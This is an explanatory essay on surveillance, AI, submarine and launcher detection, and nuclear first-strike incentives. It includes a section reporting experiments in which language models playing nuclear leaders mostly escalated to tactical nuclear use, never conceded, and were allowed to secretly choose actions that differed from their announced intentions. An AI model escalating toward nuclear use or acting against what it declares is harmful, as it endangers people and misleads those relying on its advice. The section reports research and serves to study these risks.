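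### New ways to detect submarines

In the most thorough recent review, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examines quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He finds that, of these, only the use of AI to process passive sonar could improve detection, and he describes the gain as evolutionary. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. He limits this conclusion to submarine forces that are survivable now, so it offers little reassurance to a country with noisy submarines.

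Pimpale is more optimistic about the other methods, partly because several depend on software that AI could improve quickly. A moving submarine disturbs and warms the water, and radar satellites might detect the effect on the surface. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine travelling at five knots and a depth of 100 metres would produce no detectable waves. Stefanick found no available evidence that radar satellites can reliably find submarines that stay deep and slow, as missile submarines do on patrol.

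Lasers can detect a submarine down to a depth of about 200 metres, according to Pimpale, and China is working on a system meant to reach 500 metres. Cloud and sea ice block the lasers. Magnetic sensors work in any weather, but a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive has only ten times the range. The Earth's magnetic field also fluctuates by far more than the signal such a sensor is designed to measure.

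Pimpale's most speculative idea is to detect neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits in vast numbers and that no shielding can stop. Physicists recently detected reactor neutrinos with a target weighing only three kilograms, placed about 20 metres from a power station's reactor. At 20 kilometres the signal would be a million times weaker, and it would be weaker still from a submarine's reactor, which is much less powerful.

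Underwater drones could follow a submarine from port, so an adversary would not have to search the whole ocean for it. Horowitz doubts that they can do this reliably, because a small vehicle has little room for batteries and sensors, must stay quiet, and has trouble sending its position through water. Fetter and Sankaran think that only a nuclear-powered drone would have the speed and endurance to keep up. A submarine can also lead its pursuer past its own side's microphones or warships, which the Soviet navy called "delousing".

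Warming oceans may make submarines harder to detect. NATO scientists modelled the effect of warming on underwater sound and found that it could sharply reduce sonar's range in areas such as the North Atlantic and the western Pacific, according to EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*. A warmer surface bends sound down into cooler layers, away from some sonar receivers. Scholars had paid little attention to such effects on military power, according to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024).

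### Submarines that stay near home

Russia and China mostly keep their submarines in defended waters near home, called bastions, rather than relying on the size of the ocean to hide them. They do this because their submarines are easier to detect and would have to pass American allies to reach open water. Russia's bastions are in the Arctic and the north-west Pacific. China is thought to use the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, among other waters.

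A bastion such as the South China Sea is far smaller than the area open to American submarines. It covers about 3.5 million square kilometres, so about 1,200 of Fetter and Sankaran's underwater vehicles could sweep it once a day, compared with 100,000 for the American patrol area. A fleet of 1,200 is at least conceivable, but China would use ships, aircraft, mines and microphones to hunt the vehicles while they searched.

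Stefanick expects new technology to protect submarines more than it threatens them. A navy can install and repair sensors more easily in its own waters than off an opponent's coast. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt an opponent's submarines, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in its Atlantic and Pacific fleets in 1985. In a war, it would need them for many other tasks too.

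China's recent programmes fit this expectation. According to Small Wars Journal, the Transparent Ocean Initiative is a network of sensors from the seabed to space, meant to track submarines in the South China Sea. Horowitz's *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026) describes China's undersea build-up as arguably the most consequential since the Cold War and says it aims to undermine American superiority. Sensors in the South China Sea can help China detect American attack submarines that come to hunt its own, but they would not find an American missile submarine in the middle of the Pacific.

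Chinese articles have gone further, claiming that an AI-assisted system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Asia Times reports that Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a British defence institute, think such a system would require many layers of connected sensors and a lot of data on how each target sounds. Even if the claim were true everywhere in the ocean, an attacker could not count on disarming the United States. If eight American submarines were at sea and each had an independent 5% chance of surviving, there would be a 34% chance that at least one survived, with its 20 missiles.

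Pimpale and Stefanick disagree mainly about how evenly technology will advance. Stefanick assumes that the United States, Russia and China will improve their sensors and defences at roughly the same pace. Pimpale assumes that one country pulls far ahead in AI and deploys new sensors before the others can redesign their submarines, which takes at least five to seven years even with AI. If that happened, a bastion would probably become unsafe before the open ocean did, because the leading country would have much less water to search.

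### Large and small arsenals

The number of weapons an attacker must find matters as much as the quality of his sensors. If he has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, he has a 60% chance of disarming a country with ten launchers but almost no chance of disarming one with a hundred. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker who had destroyed the others in port would need to find only one more. That would be much easier than finding eight American submarines, but still very difficult in the open Atlantic.

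North Korea is the most exposed of the states that rely on mobile missiles. It covers about 120,000 square kilometres, roughly an eightieth of China's area, so satellites have far less ground to search. American and South Korean aircraft and missiles are also close by. If a weapon could arrive five minutes after the last sighting, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour would be within an area of about 35 square kilometres, compared with 1,260 if the weapon took 30 minutes. Along a single road, the launcher would be within a stretch of less than seven kilometres after five minutes, and the attacker might not need nuclear weapons to destroy it.

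Missile defence also works better against a small force. If each interceptor has a 55% chance of stopping a warhead, which is Pimpale's figure, four US interceptors would have a 96% chance of stopping a single surviving North Korean missile with one warhead. Those interceptors would not protect Seoul or Tokyo, which are within range of many shorter-range North Korean missiles. An attacker who wanted to protect South Korea and Japan would have to find those missiles' launchers too, which would raise the number of weapons to find from a few dozen to several hundred.

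North Korea can make the search harder. Its mountains block some radar views, it has many tunnels, and its newer solid-fuel missiles need less preparation in the open than liquid-fuelled ones. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, and the US Air Force's survey afterwards could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Sensors are far better now, but if a launcher stays inside a mountain for all but a few minutes of a crisis, even a perfect satellite can detect it only during those minutes.

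## How better surveillance changes the incentive to strike first

Fewer surprises don't always make a crisis safer. Surveillance calms rivals when it shows each of them that no attack is coming, but it can also show one side where the other keeps its nuclear weapons. The side that finds the weapons then has more reason to strike first because it might succeed in destroying them, and the other side has more reason to strike first because it might lose them if it waits.

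### The fear of being struck first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he can guess what the householder is thinking. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

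Suppose a leader must either strike or wait. The leader's country loses nothing if there is peace, 40 units if it strikes first, because some enemy weapons would survive and hit back, and 100 units if it is struck first. If the leader thinks the rival will attack with probability *p*, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking first brings the smaller loss once *p* is above 40%. In general the threshold is *F*/*S*, where *F* is the loss from striking first and *S* is the loss from being struck first.

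| Situation | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Threshold for striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Better targeting data | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Better warning | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| Both | 10 | 60 | 17% |

Targeting data make a first strike more tempting because fewer enemy weapons would survive it. Warning makes waiting safer because the state can shelter its leaders and disperse its forces before an attack lands. If a state's satellites provide both, the chance of enemy attack above which striking first is the better choice falls from 40% to 17%. For a leader who puts that chance at 20% during a crisis, waiting would be the better choice without the satellites, but striking first is the better choice with them, unless the satellite data also lower the leader's estimate below 17%.

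Better surveillance may well reduce the incentive to strike first, since a leader who can see that the other side's bombers are parked and its submarines are in port has less to fear. A false alarm has the opposite effect. In the earlier warning-system example, one alert raised the estimated chance of attack to 15%. A leader who would consider striking first only above a 40% chance can still wait and check, but for a leader with a 10% threshold, the alert alone makes striking look better than waiting.

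The two sides' fears also reinforce each other. If country A acquires the targeting data and country B finds out, B's own threshold for striking first stays at 40%. But B knows that A might now strike on weak evidence, so B raises its estimate of the chance that A will attack. A can see that B has become more nervous, so A has to raise its estimate of the chance that B will attack.

This model probably exaggerates how easily leaders would strike. The United States had many times more nuclear warheads than the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and President Kennedy still did not attack. If a leader thinks losing three cities is nearly as bad as losing thirty, the loss from a first strike that leaves a few enemy missiles intact might be 90 instead of 10. The threshold is then 90%, and better targeting hardly changes it until the leader believes the strike would destroy every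 enemy missile.

### Evidence that satellites calm rivals

The best statistical evidence for the hopeful view comes from Early and Gartzke's *Spying from Space* (2021), which studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Military disputes with many casualties were significantly less likely if either state had reconnaissance satellites, especially if both did. Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke say the result holds after accounting for the states' power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

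Early and Gartzke's explanation depends on states knowing that satellites are watching them. Unlike a human spy, a satellite remains useful after the target finds out about it. A would-be attacker therefore knows he has lost the advantage of surprise and may prefer to negotiate. They accept that satellites also help attackers, but argue that when both sides can see a military advantage and neither can easily remove it, the weaker side usually makes concessions and no war follows.

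The first countries to own spy satellites were also nuclear powers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the satellites from that of the weapons. The data stop in 2010, before satellites could revisit a target many times a day. A lower risk of serious disputes also does not show that a nuclear crisis is less likely to end in a first strike.

In January 2022 Early and Gartzke applied their theory to Ukraine in an article for Good Authority, a political science website. They wrote that Russia could no longer surprise its neighbour, so it would need a massive, expensive and risky invasion, which could make Putin hesitate. They warned that satellites are much better at showing what a state is doing than why. Russia invaded about six weeks later. The invasion was large and visible, the kind satellites should discourage most, although one war does not overturn a pattern across sixty years.

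The Cold War offers better support. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) argues that American and Soviet satellites gave both sides the intelligence they had lacked in its early years, when Washington feared bomber and missile gaps that did not exist. President Carter called such satellites "enormously important in stabilizing world affairs".

But those satellites could reassure a rival without threatening it much. Until the end of 1976, American photographic satellites sent their film back to Earth in capsules, so analysts often saw the pictures days or weeks late. That was soon enough to count silos but far too late to hit a mobile launcher. Some American satellite data now reach users in less than ten minutes. With so little delay, satellites could help target mobile launchers as well as count weapons, so there is less reason to expect the Cold War experience to repeat itself.

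### When inspectors see too much

Governments have often refused inspections that would have reassured their rivals. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to detect cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side could use the information to attack.

In their model, one state can secretly invest in new weapons. In each period the investment succeeds with probability *λ*, and the rival notices at once. If it has not succeeded, the rival still detects it with probability *τ*. The chance that cheating comes to light is therefore

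*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*).

If *λ* is 10% and *τ* is 20%, the chance is 28%. If better satellites raise *τ* to 70%, the chance rises to 73%, and a state that values the agreement has much less reason to cheat. Satellites can therefore make an agreement possible without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman think improvements in satellites explain why the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear forces in 1964 but reached agreement in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which ended in 1972. AI that detects cheating more reliably could have the same effect.

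Inspectors can detect more than satellites can, but they also see things that have nothing to do with the agreement they are checking. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes and also guarded him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping his opponents plot against him. Saddam obstructed inspections at these sites to protect himself, American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

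Hiding weakness can be as good a reason to keep inspectors out as hiding violations. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material were so low, a shortage the head of the navy's ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspections had revealed this to France, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

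In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state under suspicion chooses whether to allow closer monitoring. Persistent satellite surveillance takes away part of that choice. North Korea, for example, can expel inspectors but has no comparable way to keep out radar satellites that pass overhead every half-hour. Images that prove it has built no extra launchers may also show where its existing ones are parked.

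### Secret advantages and imagined ones

Early and Gartzke's argument works only if a state knows what its rival can see, and AI makes this harder to know. Amateurs can track a satellite with a telescope, but the software that analyses its images runs on classified computers. Depending on that software, a rival using the same type of satellite might follow a launcher to its shelter or lose it in a forest.

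A capability that depends on secrecy cannot deter an opponent who doesn't know about it, but revealing it may let the opponent defeat it. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, who documented how well the United States tracked Soviet submarines, argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal such a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the opponent could counter it.

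Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give examples of capabilities the United States kept hidden. In the 1960s it kept secret how well it could track Soviet missile submarines, and when a spy ring revealed this, countermeasures set American tracking back by years. East German intelligence sources also described CANOPY WING, an American programme of the early 1980s meant to disrupt Soviet military communications, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could have fixed the weakness in its communications fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to keep the programme secret.

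Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, replies that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. He also points out that a system kept completely secret may fail when it is needed, because its crews have never practised with it under realistic conditions. That risk should make a leader hesitate to rely on secret software for a first strike.

An advantage can also be dangerous because it is secret. If A acquires targeting data that lower its threshold for striking first to 10%, and B doesn't know, B sees no reason to disperse its missiles or to be more careful about alarming A. If B then finds out during a crisis, its estimate of the chance of attack may jump within hours. When each side knows what the other can do, both have time to adjust. But if both can find and destroy each other's weapons, each has a low threshold and knows that the other does too.

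False beliefs can be just as harmful. If B wrongly thinks A can find its launchers, A cannot easily prove that its software is worse than B fears. A may also overrate its own software. Suppose A believes it would lose 10 by striking first when it would really lose 40, and puts the chance of an attack by B at 20%. Waiting would mean an average loss of 20, so A strikes because it expects to lose 10 less that way. It actually loses 20 more than it would have lost on average by waiting.

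In the early 1980s, the KGB, the Soviet security service, used a computer model to estimate how vulnerable the Soviet Union was. A US presidential advisory board described the model in a 1990 review that became public in 2015. It compared Soviet power with American power, using about 40,000 weighted pieces of data. The model fixed American power at 100, and officials considered a Soviet score of 60 safe. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Over the same period, KGB officers abroad were collecting signs of a Western nuclear attack that no Western government was planning. The score was not the only cause of Soviet officials' fear of an attack, but it seemed to confirm that fear.

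### What an exposed state might do

Dispersal is usually the fastest response for a state that fears for its weapons. Once launchers leave their garrisons and submarines go to sea, they are much harder to destroy. But the attacker can anticipate this. In the model, B's dispersal might raise A's cost of striking first from 10 back to 40 within a few hours, so A has the strongest reason to strike just as B begins to move its weapons.

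*Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a CSIS study by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, includes this danger among the risks it associates with 28 surveillance technologies. It also warns that sensors which predict an opponent's next move may increase the opponent's "use or lose" pressure, the fear that it must fire its weapons before it loses them. Another risk is that intrusive surveillance could escalate a crisis. If one side flies a drone over the other's territory, the other could mistake it for the start of an attack and shoot it down, and the first would have to accept the loss or retaliate. Much the same thing happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then called them off.

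An exposed state can also try to blind its opponent. Jamming a radar satellite for an hour might let every launcher reach a new shelter. But Hersman and colleagues point out that many satellites serve both conventional and nuclear missions. If B jams a satellite only to hide its launchers, A may also lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack, and may take the jamming as a sign that one is coming.

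Building more weapons is slower and less likely to start a war by accident. With 300 launchers instead of 100, a state can lose far more of them and still retaliate. But its rival can watch the construction and may decide to build more weapons too. China's new silos have had this effect in the United States, whatever China's reasons for building them.

Leaders who fear that the first strike would kill them can authorise commanders in advance to retaliate. This makes an attack less attractive but increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake. The Soviet Union tried to avoid this problem with a system called Perimeter. Horowitz explains that, by most accounts, Perimeter would pass launch authority to local commanders and launch rockets that broadcast the order to fire if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the General Staff. A leader who trusts such a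 system can wait when an alarm is doubtful, because retaliation no longer depends on his survival. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system did nothing to deter an American attack.

### Launch on warning and the alarm of 1983

A state can also prepare to fire its missiles while the enemy's warheads are still in the air, a policy called launch on warning. This protects even missiles whose position the enemy knows exactly, because their silos will be empty when the warheads arrive. The United States and Russia have long kept this option, and the US Defense Department thinks China is working towards it.

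Launch on warning makes a deliberate attack less likely to succeed, but it also means a false alarm could start a war. Suppose a system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years and its operators recognize 98% of them as false. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 0.2% a year, or about 10% over fifty years. If two rivals both adopt the policy, the chance that at least one launches by mistake in that time is about 18%. If one state's operators trust the machine too much and catch only 90% of false alarms, its own risk rises to nearly 40% over fifty years.

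Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. He was right. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from clouds, not the flames of rockets. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, so reporting an attack would not have made war certain, but his superiors would have had only minutes to decide how to respond.

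Horowitz uses this case to explain what could go wrong with AI. The 1983 system involved no machine learning. A modern one would have to be trained on simulated attacks, since there are no records of real ones, and the simulations might not include that kind of sunlight. A government that trusted the program might also remove the watch officer, or keep one who no longer thought it was his job to disagree with it.

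But AI could also have helped Petrov. A program that compared the satellite data with the radar and with every earlier case of glare might have identified the alarm as false in seconds. The danger comes mainly from connecting such a program more closely to the decision to launch.

### Horowitz on which states will take risks

Horowitz expects the states that are least sure of their second-strike capability to take the greatest risks with AI. A country with well-hidden submarines has little to gain from automating its response, but one that could lose all its nuclear forces in half an hour may accept a less reliable system if it is faster. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted to automate. Autocrats may also prefer a machine that can't refuse an order, because they distrust their own soldiers.

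In the cycle of trust that Horowitz describes, the early period of overconfidence is the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because a government might delegate early warning to an algorithm that isn't ready, or overrate its surveillance and take chances in a crisis. In the period of distrust that follows, officers might ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz adds that a little distrust can be useful even in this period, because it keeps people checking.

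His theory implies that one state's surveillance can affect how dangerously another uses AI. If American satellites make North Korea less sure that its launchers would survive an attack, North Korea has more reason to delegate or automate the decision to fire. The United States would then have less time to correct a mistake, even though it knew more about North Korean forces.

Horowitz says that nobody yet has the evidence to test these claims. Russia is an awkward case for him because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and should feel secure, yet it has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weakness in conventional forces compared with the United States. That is plausible, but it means that a government's confidence in its second-strike capability is not enough to predict what it will do.

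### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave as leaders or advisers in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

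At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rarer and happened three times. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step, and a random "accident" built into the game turned it into all-out war.

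Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. This fits the worry about leaders who think they must act before they lose their weapons. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of the scenarios' other details.

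The rules of the game probably caused most of the violence. The models played to win, and every game had a winner. Payne gave one of the leaders a risk-tolerant personality, and some prompts included the line "this opportunity may not come again". No humans played the same roles for comparison, and AI companies have since replaced all three models.

A much larger test had less alarming results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend one of several listed actions in 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

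Repetition explains part of the gap between the two studies. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices in total. If each choice carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would have included it. The rest of the gap, from 47% to 95%, must come from other features of the design, such as playing to win against an opponent who retaliates.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy, since a weaker state may rely more on nuclear threats. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's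 survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

The language of a question can change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models each had to choose one action in the last round of a fixed crisis, with only the language varied. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

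None of these experiments shows what a government's own system would do with classified data and a human in charge. But they give leaders a reason to ask for the same advice several times, in different words, before relying on it, because a model might recommend a nuclear threat once and not recommend it when asked again.

### Forces that need less warning

A government can reduce the danger by making a first strike less worthwhile, by making waiting safer or by lowering the rival's fear of attack. The first two don't require the rival's agreement. Submarines at sea, missiles with one warhead each and command posts that would survive an attack give leaders less reason to hurry. A state can also regularly send some of its launchers on patrol in peacetime. A rival used to seeing launchers leave their garrisons is less likely to mistake a departure during a crisis for preparation to fire.

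States can also put nuclear communications and warning on different satellites from those that guide conventional weapons. An opponent could then jam the conventional satellites without seeming to prepare a nuclear attack. But states must pay for a second set of satellites, and the opponent learns from the separation which ones matter most.

Two rivals would be safer if both had only week-old images, which are enough to count launchers but useless for hitting one on the move. Such a limit would be hard to arrange because neither could check that the other had stopped collecting live images.

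### Notifications, satellites and human control

Notification agreements are among the easiest to make because the notices reveal little that would help an attacker. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow tell each other at least 24 hours before they launch a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. The agreement is separate from New START and did not expire with it. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending these notices even though it had suspended its participation in New START. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it notified Washington before testing a missile over the Pacific in September 2024.

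Treaty protection for satellites has weakened. In SALT I, the two superpowers promised not to interfere with the satellites they used to check each other's compliance or deliberately hide their forces from those satellites. Later treaties repeated these promises. New START, the last of them to cover long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), Open Skies and Conventional Forces in Europe treaties among the other agreements states have abandoned.

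A new promise not to interfere with each other's satellites would still be in both sides' interest if they value warning more than the ability to blind each other. But a state with exposed launchers might refuse, because jamming satellites could be its best way to protect them. It would be more likely to agree if the promise covered only satellites that detect missile launches and excluded those that can track lorries.

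The INF Treaty of 1987 shows how careful design can make inspections acceptable. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms, so the two sides settled on more limited access. The United States used a sensor to check whether missiles leaving one Soviet factory were of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. A computer program might one day do this, if both sides could check that it revealed nothing else.

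Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. States would share information about the systems they deploy, so that a malfunctioning drone would be less likely to be mistaken for an attack. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi offer five other practical measures to reduce arms racing and accidental escalation between the United States, Russia and China. The main obstacle is political. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must first be willing to make a deal, and at the time of writing they did not seem to be.

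In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement with no means of verification, and it does not cover the software that detects missiles, tracks launchers or summarises intelligence for the person deciding. A president could therefore keep the promise and still order a launch because of a software error. In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues still counted the United States and China among seven nuclear-armed states that have made some such commitment. The two nuclear-armed states they did not count are Israel and North Korea, and North Korea's launchers are among the easiest for an opponent to find.
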